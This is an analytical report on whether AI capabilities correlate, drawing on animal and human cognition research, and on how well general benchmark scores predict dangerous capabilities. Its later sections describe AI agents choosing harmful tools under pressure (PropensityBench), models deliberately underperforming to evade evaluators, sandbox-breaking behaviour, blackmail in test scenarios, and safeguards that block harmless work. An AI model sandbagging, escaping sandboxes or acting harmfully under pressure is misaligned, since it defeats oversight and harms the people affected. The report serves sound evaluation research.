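Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-Human Animals?*, combined 555 correlations between cognitive measures and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). They consider this fairly weak support for general intelligence in animals, and argue that researchers have relied too heavily on methods such as principal components. By the formula above, five tests that correlate at 0.185 give a first component with 35% of the variance, so a percentage close to the human figure can come from correlations well under half as strong as those in people.

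Unreliable tests are the main reason for caution about the low average. Spearman's correction divides an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. A test whose scores are unaffected by chance has a reliability of 1. If animal tests typically had a reliability of 0.4, the average of 0.185 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.185 / 0.4, or 0.46, which is close to the human figure. If their reliability were 0.8, the true correlation would be only 0.23.

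Many of these tests may be unreliable. The pheasants were inconsistent even on similar tasks, and a study of the Australian magpies found that their spatial memory scores were not repeatable over the long term. An animal may get only a few trials, and it may be hungry one day and distracted the next. The meta-analysis shows that scores on different animal tests have little in common, but we cannot tell from it how much of that is due to the animals' abilities and how much to the tests.

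Reliability also helps explain why species comparisons give stronger results. Averages over many animals contain less random error, and species differ from one another more than animals of the same species do. In the data from Amici and colleagues, lasting differences between individuals accounted for less than 4% of the variance.

### Autism and Williams syndrome

Tests are more reliable for people than for animals, and some conditions leave people much better at some abilities than others. Two of these conditions have been central to the debate about whether social modelling is a separate ability.

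In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith told three groups of children the story of Sally and Anne. Only 4 of 20 autistic children said that Sally would look for her marble where she had left it, compared with 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome and 23 of 27 typically developing children. The autistic children had the highest average mental age, so low general ability could not explain their mistakes. The researchers proposed that autism involves a specific difficulty in representing beliefs.

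Later work made the dissociation less clear. Francesca Happé found in 1995 that autistic children do pass such tests, but usually when their language is more advanced than that of other children who pass. They had an even chance of passing at a verbal mental age of about nine, compared with four for the others. Deaf children whose parents do not sign fluently also tend to pass late, which suggests that the tests partly measure experience of conversation. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argues that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other, so the difficulty is mutual.

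Autism does not clearly separate social modelling from planning either. In 1991 Sally Ozonoff and colleagues gave autistic people tests that included the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires planning a series of moves. Difficulties with planning and related skills were widespread in the group, but only some had trouble with simple false-belief questions.

Williams syndrome once looked like the opposite of autism, which would have completed a double dissociation between social understanding and general ability. It results from the loss of about 26 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. Most people with it have an intellectual disability and find it very hard to copy a pattern with blocks, but they speak comparatively well and take an intense interest in other people. Some researchers concluded that social understanding can be preserved when general ability is low.

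In 2000, Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan found that children with Williams syndrome did no better on false-belief tests than children of similar age and IQ who had other conditions. They proposed that social understanding has two parts, one for reading feelings from faces and voices and another for reasoning about beliefs, and that Williams syndrome spares only the first. A later study from the same group cast doubt on whether it spares even the first, because people with the syndrome recognised emotions no better than others with learning difficulties.

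Annette Karmiloff-Smith objected more broadly that an adult's uneven profile does not show which abilities were separate to begin with. She and colleagues compared people with Williams syndrome and people with Down syndrome at different ages. Adults with Williams syndrome had better vocabularies than adults with Down syndrome but were worse with numbers. Infants in the two groups were equally delayed in vocabulary, and those with Williams syndrome were better at telling small numbers apart.

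## How far does the evidence from animals and humans apply to AI?

Capuchin monkeys do better than macaques on some tasks and worse on others. From this we can conclude that an AI system could also be strong in one ability and weak in another, but animals are poor evidence for how often this happens in trained systems.

### The argument from animals to machines

The argument has three steps:

1. In some animals, two abilities vary separately, so that one species is better at the first and worse at the second.
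2. Therefore no general law makes those two abilities rise and fall together in every mind.
3. Therefore no such law applies to machines, and the abilities may separate there as well.

A single counterexample refutes a universal law, so the second and third steps follow if the first is true. But we can't infer how often the abilities occur separately in AI, because that depends on how the systems acquired them. Similarly, penguins show that an animal can have wings and be unable to fly, but we couldn't use them to estimate how many aircraft can fly.

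The first step is also weak for planning and social modelling. The reversal between capuchins and macaques involved pulling in food and tracking hidden food, and neither task tested those capabilities. AlphaGo is a clearer counterexample than either monkey because it plans without representing anybody's beliefs. It is also an AI system, so using it as evidence doesn't require generalising from animals.

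The opposite argument, that abilities go together in AI because they tend to go together across primate species, has the same gap. Amici and colleagues mention that more connections between brain cells might improve processing throughout the brain, even if separate regions handle separate tasks. Increasing a language model's size might have a similar effect, but only experiments on models can establish whether it does.

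### What a reversal proves

Amici and colleagues argue that specific abilities must exist if one species beats another on task A but loses to it on task B. If a single general ability determined both results, the species that won at A would have more of it, and since having more should never hurt at B, that species could not lose there. The researchers consider the existence of specific abilities settled because such reversals are fairly common. The remaining question is how much of the variance a common factor explains.

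The comparison of capuchins and macaques is strong evidence that the two species are better at different tasks. The probability that capuchins were better at the support tasks exceeded 99%, as did the probability that macaques were better at the transposition tasks. One person tested both species, and each domain included several tasks.

A reversal only proves that something besides general ability affected at least one of the results. This could be a mental ability, or it could be eyesight, grip or familiarity with the equipment. For AI models, it could be the answer format or the harness around the model.

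### When is a reversal between two AI models real?

Chance is the first explanation to rule out when two models swap ranks between tests. If the models are equally good on each test, random error will put a different one ahead on each about half the time. Thirty models form 435 pairs, so a large table of scores will contain many meaningless reversals.

Suppose that model A leads model B by 62% to 58% on one test and trails it by 55% to 59% on another, and that each test has 200 questions. The standard error of the first difference is

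√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points, which is more than the difference itself. The second difference is just as uncertain. It would take about 1,200 questions per test to make each difference twice its standard error. Fewer might do if both models answered the same questions, because both would then face the same easy and hard ones.

Differences between very low scores are also uninformative. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns to act in unfamiliar, abstract environments. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scores 0.43%, more than double Claude Opus 4.7's 0.18%, but both models fail almost completely.

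The harness can affect a benchmark score more than the choice of model does. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special harness and 62.7% with the standard one. A rival that scored 80% would be about 20 points behind the first result but about 17 points ahead of the second.

The format of a test can make models do much better than people on one task and much worse on a similar one. The 54 models in *CogBattery* did better than people at repeating nine digits forwards (75% correct against 33%) but worse at repeating three digits backwards (61% against 96%). These gaps are too large to be due to chance. But the digits stayed visible to the models while they answered, so the models could repeat them forwards by copying, whereas people had to remember them. The results therefore do not show that the models have two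 separate kinds of memory.

A convincing reversal should hold up across several tests of each ability, with another harness, and after changes that should make no difference. Voudouris mentions a study in which adding blank space to the instructions changed some models' answers. The opposite strengths of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano in social cognition and planning, described earlier, are too large to be noise. The estimates draw on many benchmarks, but they all come from a single rating method, so a second method would be a useful check.

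### Related species and related models

One sound reversal is enough to show that two abilities can vary separately. Estimating how often they do requires many independent cases, and closely related species are not independent cases. Chimpanzees and bonobos, for example, are closely related and performed similarly in all four domains that Amici and colleagues tested.

Language models can be related in several ways. Two models may have the same architecture or training text, or both may be modified versions of a third. Developers can also train several models on the answers of another, called the teacher, and all of them may then have the teacher's weaknesses.

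A formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a sample has n models in families of m models each, and that two capabilities are in fact unrelated. For judging whether they correlate, the sample is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂)

independent models, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of the variance in each capability that lie between families. With 30 models in five families of six, and shares of 0.8, this is 30 / (1 + 5 × 0.64), or about 7. A correlation of 0.36 is statistically significant at the 5% level with 30 independent models. With seven, it has to reach about 0.75.

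Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from genetics to find out which models are related. They gave each model 128 unfinished lines of mathematics or code and had it continue each line 32 times. They then compared the first four characters of the continuations. In their analogy, a model is a population, an unfinished line is a gene, and each continuation is a variant of that gene. The similarity of two models is

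S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² · Σ P₂²)

Here P₁ and P₂ are how often each model gives a particular continuation, and the sums cover all continuations of all lines. Suppose there is only one line. The first model continues it with "the" 80% of the time and "one" 20% of the time, and the second with "the" 60% of the time and "one" 40% of the time. The numerator is 0.56, the denominator is √(0.68 × 0.52), and the similarity is 0.94. Scores range from 0, for models with no continuation in common, to 1, for identical models. Yax and colleagues converted the similarities into distances and used a standard algorithm to draw a family tree from them.

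The tree had the correct branches for five models whose descent from Mistral 7B is public. When applied to 111 open and 45 closed models, the method grouped most known families into clusters. It also mixed some models from different developers, including OPT, Pythia and one version of Falcon. All three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Models from different companies are therefore not necessarily independent.

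Yax and colleagues also used the similarities to predict open models' scores on six benchmarks. For each prediction, they left out the model's whole family, so the prediction could not be based on a closely related model's score. Predicted and actual scores still correlated at 0.68 on average, and the predictions explained about 48% of the variance.

Common descent is probably not the only reason models produce similar continuations. Two strong models may continue a mathematical solution in the same way because both get it right. A family tree also can't easily represent a model that learned from several teacher models. Still, if such short continuations can predict half the variation in benchmark scores, a list of thirty models probably contains far fewer than thirty independent cases.

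One remedy is to treat model families as the unit of analysis. The 54 models in *CogBattery* belong to 23 families, and the researchers repeated their analysis many times with families drawn at random. The second of their two dimensions depended heavily on which families were drawn. Its similarity to the original ranged from 0.42 to 0.995, where 1 means identical.

A reversal is, if anything, stronger evidence when it occurs between close relatives, because nothing they have in common can explain their opposite strengths.

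### How training differs from evolution

Evolution favours abilities that suit an animal's way of life. Amici and colleagues suggest that spider monkeys do well on support tasks because their groups constantly split up and merge, which may reward an ability to understand relations. Orangutans live apart and compete less directly for food, which may explain why they are less impulsive. But AI developers choose what to train, so they can combine skills that no way of life would favour together. They can also remove a weakness quickly, so a survey of AI abilities goes out of date much faster than a survey of monkeys. The ARC-AGI-3 scores below 1% date from spring 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard harness.

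Language models learn from human text, which is full of people making plans, using tools and guessing what others think. Some grasp of all three helps a model predict that text, so training favours developing these capabilities together for a reason that does not apply to other animals. Models may still lack skills that people seldom write about.

Tests designed for people are also harder to interpret when AI models take them. Adults solving a planning puzzle differ so little in how well they see the page, remember the instructions and understand the question that these abilities hardly affect who scores higher, but AI models may differ in them a great deal. On the 13 cognitive functions tested in *AwarenessBench* (2026), the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 45.27 points among models and 9.44 among groups of people. This contrast is exaggerated because the human figures are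 averages for three groups, which hide the differences between individuals.

The methods of animal research apply to AI better than its findings do. Voudouris retells a story from 1892 about a cat that opened a door by jumping up and pressing the latch. The cat may have understood the latch, copied people or learned by trial and error. Testing it on a different door would help to distinguish these explanations, because a cat that understood latches could probably open the new door, while one that had learned a fixed routine could not. Voudouris and colleagues similarly test AI agents in the Animal-AI Environment, a virtual laboratory whose tasks include using tools and tracking hidden objects. The tasks need no language, so they can also be used to test agents that have none.

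### Two frameworks based on human abilities

Two groups have proposed measuring AI against a list of human abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analyses. It has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total:

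| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

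Both profiles are very uneven, but GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in every domain. Theory of mind and planning are both part of on-the-spot reasoning, where they are worth 2% and 1%. GPT-4 scored zero on both, and GPT-5 got full marks on both. This shared rise is no evidence of a correlation, because any two measures that differ between two models must correlate at exactly 1 or −1. The scoring is also coarse. GPT-4 answers basic questions about beliefs almost perfectly, so its zero for theory of mind probably means that it failed a demanding test, not that it lacked the ability entirely.

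Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the scores for every domain. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects that averaging the domain scores hides imbalances. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the definition for not stating whether performing well when prompted is enough to meet it.

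Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose eight basic faculties and two composite ones that combine them. Tool use falls under generation, planning under executive functions, and social modelling under social cognition, which is one of the composites. A composite draws on the basic faculties by definition, so scores for social cognition would probably correlate with the others even if no general ability existed.

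The proposal is stricter about comparison with people. It calls for secret test questions, independent checks, and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a search engine as a workaround that can hide poor memory, while Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools. The same chatbot could therefore have a weak memory in one framework's profile and a strong one in the other's.

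Few later results exist. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. DeepMind's published profiles are hypothetical, and the work since then seems to have gone into building tests. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in evaluation, including executive functions and social cognition. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a prize-winner describes designing a test of executive functions.

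*AwarenessBench* is a more recent comparison that covers a different list of abilities. The best model beat all three human groups on 9 of the 13 functions, but the leading models did worse than people on metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and self-awareness.

### Are human categories the right ones for machines?

*CogBattery* directly tested whether the groups psychologists use to classify human abilities also apply to language models. Its 13 tasks fall into five such groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition. If the groups apply, a model's score on one working-memory task should help predict its score on another, even when its overall performance is already known.

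The researchers first predicted each score from the model's general level. Adding its scores on other tasks in the same group lowered the prediction error by only 3% (95% confidence interval −6% to 6%). Of the 600,600 ways to sort the tasks into groups of the same sizes, about 15% did at least as well as the psychologists' groups. To check that the method could have found real groups, the researchers simulated scores with groupings about as strong as those in people. In 97 of 100 simulations, no more than 5% of the alternatives did at least as well as the true groups. The result may not extend beyond these written versions of the tasks, or to closed models, which the study did not include.

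Burnell and colleagues expect that some human faculties will be irrelevant to machines and that some machine abilities will fit none of the ten faculties on their list. They have already added text perception, because a language model receives text directly instead of seeing or hearing it. The list also describes only what a system can do, not how it does it.

Human ability categories are more useful for comparing an AI system with the people whose work it might do than for predicting which of its abilities will improve together. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. No healthy adult has that combination, so human data offer little guidance on what else such a system can do.

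## How well do general test scores predict dangerous capabilities?

Developers often have to judge whether a new model has a dangerous capability before anyone has tested it thoroughly. They can use results from other models: if those with low general scores have nearly always been poor at hacking, a new model with a low general score probably will be too. This reasoning is most reliable for conventionally trained models that are far less capable than the leading ones. It can fail completely for a model with unusual training. General scores are also a poor guide to whether a model will refuse harmful requests.

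### Why developers use proxy tests

The most realistic way to test for a dangerous capability is to imitate the harm. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, researchers can give novices safe laboratory tasks that require similar skills. Some novices use the model and others use only ordinary online sources. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps.

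Few developers could do this for every model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body for leading AI developers, describes two cheaper approaches as well:

| Approach | What testers do | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Relative assessment | Compare the model's benchmark scores with those of an older model | A matter of days |
| Bottleneck assessment | Test a specific skill that experts think most attackers lack | From a few days to a couple of weeks |
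| Threat simulation | Imitate a large part of an attack, as in the trial with novices | Often too expensive to repeat for every model |

Even the simulations use proxy tests, because making a real pathogen or attacking a real power grid would be illegal and dangerous. The simulations also leave out some of the problems an attacker would face, since the researchers provide the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal.

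### Screening models that are behind the leaders

For a relative assessment, a developer picks benchmarks that correlate strongly with many other abilities, such as tests of mathematics or science, and adds some that are more closely related to the dangerous capability. The developer can conclude that a new model is safe enough if it scores below an older model that was safe without safeguards, or if it scores about the same as a model that needed safeguards and is given the same ones.

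Developers usually do no further testing for dangerous capabilities on a model they expect to score well below the leading models on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The Frontier Model Forum makes exceptions for models with specialised training, such as training mainly on DNA or protein sequences, and for models with new kinds of ability. For instance, a model that could follow laboratory work through a camera might need thorough testing even if its general scores were low.

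METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy from a research group that tests AI models, meant for developers who are behind the leaders. Under this template, a developer can treat a model as safe from catastrophic risks only if all of these conditions hold:

- the model scores below set limits on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming;
- it scores well below human experts and the leading models of early 2024 on cheap tests related to biology, hacking and AI research;
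- nobody has specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

A model with ordinary general scores could still be unusually good at biology, and the inexpensive hazard tests are meant to detect this. A model trained on DNA sequences might be unable to answer written questions, so it would score low on every test in the template however dangerous it was. The template therefore excludes such models based on their training rather than their scores.

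METR leaves the limits blank for each developer to fill in, but lists scores for comparison. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. The template calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy" for risky capabilities and therefore recommends conservative limits. A low limit will send some harmless models for extra testing, but missing a dangerous one would be much worse. Because the comparison is with early 2024, few new general-purpose models from large developers would still qualify.

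### How Anthropic uses general scores

General capability also matters in policies for the most advanced models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly more capable".

The policy's threshold for automated AI research refers more directly to general capability. One way to cross it is for progress in "aggregate capabilities" to double in speed, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. The doubling counts only if automated research could plausibly have caused much of it. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons instead depend on how much a system would help people make such weapons, which no general score can establish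 alone.

To measure the speed of progress, a developer needs a scale that covers many generations of models, such as the ECI, Epoch AI's single capability score. Anthropic has its own version, and the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* traces its use for this purpose to the company's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the companion page *Epoch AI*. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The company apparently still uses the index, since *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of its November 2026 system card (Mowshowitz, 2026), has a section headed "AECI".

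Anthropic also assesses risk by comparing a model with its other models. The risk assessment in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 begins by noting that the model does not advance the capability frontier set by the company's larger models. Anthropic also noted that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts harmfully). Besides making this comparison, the company looked for new problems in Opus 5's behaviour.

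### What a correlation of 0.73 predicts

How much a general score reveals about a dangerous capability depends on how closely the two correlate. Suppose that a general test and a test of a dangerous capability correlate at r across many systems. Express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, and assume that the scores are normally distributed. Then, for a system with general score x,

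expected score on the dangerous test = r × x

standard deviation around that expectation = √(1 − r²)

A system with an average general score (x = 0) has an average expected score on the dangerous test too. If r is 0.73, the standard deviation around that expected score is √(1 − 0.73²), or 0.68. A score one standard deviation above average on the dangerous test is then 1 / 0.68, or 1.46, of these smaller standard deviations above the expected score, and the system has about a 7% chance of scoring at least that high. If r is 0.90, the smaller standard deviation is 0.44, so the same score is 2.29 of them above the expected score and the chance is about 1%.

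The table gives the probability of scoring at least one standard deviation above average on the dangerous test:

| General score | No correlation | r = 0.73 | r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 16% | 0.6% | Under 0.001% |
| Average | 16% | 7% | 1% |
| One standard deviation above average | 16% | 35% | 41% |

If the correlation is 0.73, a system whose general score is one standard deviation below average is less than a tenth as likely as an average system to score high on the dangerous-capability test. This supports METR's advice to set low limits. At the same correlation, a policy that exempted every system with a below-average general score would miss about 7% of the systems that score at least one standard deviation above average on the dangerous-capability test. At a correlation of 0.90, it would miss about 0.4%.

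The figure of 0.73 is the average correlation Ilić and Gignac found between ordinary benchmarks, not a measurement for any dangerous capability. A general score based on many tests usually correlates more closely with each test than the tests do with one another, so 0.90 is also plausible for some hazards. But correlations weaken among models of similar strength. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that benchmark scores become less reliable as a model approaches a dangerous level, where a small gain in score could mean a large gain in real ability.

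### Why the prediction fails for unusual systems

These probabilities apply to a new system only if it resembles the systems used to calculate the correlation. Suppose a developer gives a model special training that raises its score on the dangerous-capability test by 1.5 standard deviations and leaves its general score at the average. Its expected score on the dangerous-capability test rises from the average to 1.5 standard deviations above it. At a correlation of 0.73, the model has about a 77% chance of scoring at least one standard deviation above average on that test, but the table gives 7%.

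A stronger correlation makes the error worse. At a correlation of 0.90, the table gives a 1% chance, but the true chance is about 87%, because less random variation remains to bring the score back below the line. Years of close agreement between the two tests therefore don't make the prediction reliable for a model whose training breaks the pattern. Special training can also lower a dangerous-capability score. Moonshot did this to a modest extent by removing security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

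A developer usually knows when it has trained a model on something unusual, so it can tell when not to rely on the correlation between general scores and dangerous capabilities. Outside testers often have no access to the training data. A quick test of the dangerous capability itself is valuable to them, even if its results correlate closely with general scores in ordinary models, because it can reveal a model that doesn't fit the pattern.

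### Evidence from cybersecurity

Among Anthropic's models, skill at finding security flaws has risen with general capability. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which models had to rediscover 1,829 published software flaws. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and the smaller Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%, so Mythos missed 44% fewer. Anthropic reported that in the previous generation, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests in its system card.

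These comparisons involve a few models from one company, which probably trained them on much of the same material, so they cannot show how well general scores predict hacking ability across developers. An overall score also hides differences in what each model can find. According to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm said that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos 5.2 found.

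There are exceptions even within one company's range of models. METR's template includes comparison scores from a test of finding flaws in source code, with scoring that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Claude 3 Opus scored 14.1% and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.1%, although Sonnet did better on most general tests. The one-point gap may be due to chance, but the general improvement evidently did not bring a large gain on this test.

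Written questions about hacking can be a very poor measure of hacking ability. In a small trial in *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model, all scored between 98.7% and 100% on 75 public questions. A test this easy cannot distinguish a chatbot that helps novices from a system that can break into a network.

### Evidence from biology and chemistry

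The main part of Jin and colleagues' study tests 12 commercial models, released between March 2023 and August 2026, on chemical and biological hazards. It uses multiple-choice questions on relevant science, conversations in which an automated attacker tries to wear down a model's refusals, and a rating of how usable the model's answers are when it complies.

The knowledge test is the most relevant to whether general scores predict dangerous capabilities. Most of its questions cover ordinary science that a weapon-maker would have to know, and 304 are specific to hazards. Ranking the models on those 304 questions gave nearly the same order as ranking them on the whole test, with a rank correlation of 0.93. General scientific knowledge therefore seems to be a good proxy for hazardous knowledge. The correlation is somewhat inflated because the whole test includes the 304 questions. All but 39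 of them are about chemistry, so the result is weaker evidence for biology.

Results in one science predicted results in the other less closely. The published scores give a correlation of 0.80 between accuracy in biology and in chemistry, or 0.73 without GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did far worse than any other model in chemistry. With 12 models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.80 runs from about 0.42 to 0.94. Two versions of Claude Opus even had opposite strengths:

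| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.7% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 78.6% |

The models' knowledge was also only loosely related to how usable their answers were, with a rank correlation of 0.47, which is not statistically significant for 12 models. GPT-3.5-Turbo had much less knowledge than GPT-5.5, but its answers averaged 69.6 points out of 100 for usability, compared with 72.8 for GPT-5.5. The older model may have been nearly as helpful as the newer one, but the small gap is probably at least partly due to ratings that missed real differences. A language model rated the answers, and its scores averaged 18.4 points higher than those three experts gave to 50 of the same answers. Its ranking of the answers correlated with theirs at 0.63.

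### Safety scores that measure capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmark scores with general capability across many models and found that the two often rose together. A developer could therefore improve its safety scores just by training a more capable model. Ren and colleagues used the existing term "safetywashing" for presenting a general improvement in capability as progress in safety.

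Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined newer benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, the large set of exam-style questions, and GPQA. On R-Judge, where a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which were unsafe, the correlation with MMLU depended on how they scored the answers:

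| Measure on R-Judge | Rank correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| F1, the benchmark's main score | 0.76 |
| Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on safe records only | 0.16 |

F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. In this benchmark, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labelled every record "unsafe" would catch them all and be right 52.7% of the time, which gives an F1 of 0.69 (2 × 0.527 / 1.527). Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

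Small samples gave misleading results here too. Among seven models, accuracy on safe records had a rank correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, so models that refused harmful work seemed to raise more false alarms. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Jin and colleagues' correlations need similar caution because they come from only 12 models.

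Models with more general knowledge tended to do better at customer-service tasks for a shop (rank correlation 0.60), but they were somewhat less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios (−0.44).

### Capability and propensity

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) separates the capability to recognise an unsafe action from the propensity to refrain from it. An agent receives a task and two tools for completing it. The safe tool always returns an error. The harmful tool would work, but the instructions explain the damage it would do and warn against using it. The researchers then send the agent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline or lost revenue. Both tools are simulated, so an agent needs no skill at hacking or biology to choose the harmful one.

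These are the shares of scenarios in which some of the 12 models used the harmful tool:

| Model | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% |

Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their behaviour when tested for harmful choices. They measured quality by LMArena ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The paper gives the figure once as a correlation with safety and once as a correlation with harmful choices, so it is unclear whether higher-rated models made slightly more or slightly fewer harmful choices. With 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so a moderate relationship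 in either direction remains possible. But general quality was no substitute for testing behaviour, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and the highest rate of harmful choices.

A model can look safe on a test of harmful tasks because it is too weak to complete them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared. That score falls as an agent completes more of a harmful task, so an agent that attempts the task and fails can still score well. In PropensityBench, where completing the task takes little skill, the same model chose the harmful tool in 66.5% of scenarios under pressure. Its good AgentHarm score may therefore reflect incompetence more than caution. If so, a more capable model with the same propensities would be much more dangerous.

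### Low scores caused by safeguards

Refusals create the opposite problem by making a capable model look weak. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing approved work in those fields can apply for Mythos. According to Help Net Security, when the safeguards block a request to Fable, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Fable's score on a hacking test may therefore partly measure the ability of Opus 4.8.

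The effect extends to tests that are not about hacking. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, differed by 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, although they too were the same model. It attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that blocked harmless tasks. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, so part of any improvement in Fable's scores on such tests could come from fewer blocks rather than greater capability.

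Safeguards also complicate comparisons between companies. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 did almost equally well on Jin and colleagues' knowledge test, but Opus 4 scored 89.9 for resisting the automated attacker and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.2. In 67.8% of the exchanges with Opus 4, no reply arrived, probably because a separate filter had removed it. When the researchers counted only conversations with at least one visible reply, Opus 4's score fell to 72.8, which removes more than half of the gap between the two models.

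Models may also score low because they deliberately underperform, and evaluators can't reliably detect this from a general score. To tell whether a model is unable to do a task or refuses to, the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing a version with fewer restrictions, sometimes with extra training in the dangerous skill. Anthropic similarly tested Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. Outside testers who can use only the public version will measure the model and its filters together.

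## What follows when a harm requires several capabilities at once?

An agent running a long manipulation campaign would have to plan which messages to send and in what order, use software to deliver them, and model what each target believes to choose the next message. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities. One capability on their list, political strategy, itself combines planning and social modelling.

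A general test score can help predict each capability separately. The number of systems that have all the capabilities a harm requires depends on how common each one is and how closely they correlate.

### How correlation affects combinations

Suppose that half of all systems pass a threshold for planning, half pass one for tool use and half pass one for social modelling. If the three capabilities are independent, ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, pass all three. If they correlate and follow a normal distribution, the share is

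P = 1/8 + (arcsin r₁₂ + arcsin r₁₃ + arcsin r₂₃) / 4π

Here r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃ are the three pairwise correlations, and arcsin r is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. *On the 100% Rule of Linear Programming* (2026) traces this formula to a 1953 paper by David. If all three correlations are 0.73, each arcsine is about 0.818 and the share is 0.125 + 2.455 / 12.566, or about 32%.

The average system passes 1.5 of the three thresholds whether or not the capabilities are correlated. But with the correlation, 32% of systems pass all three, 32% pass none and 36% pass one or two, compared with 75% passing one or two if the capabilities are independent.

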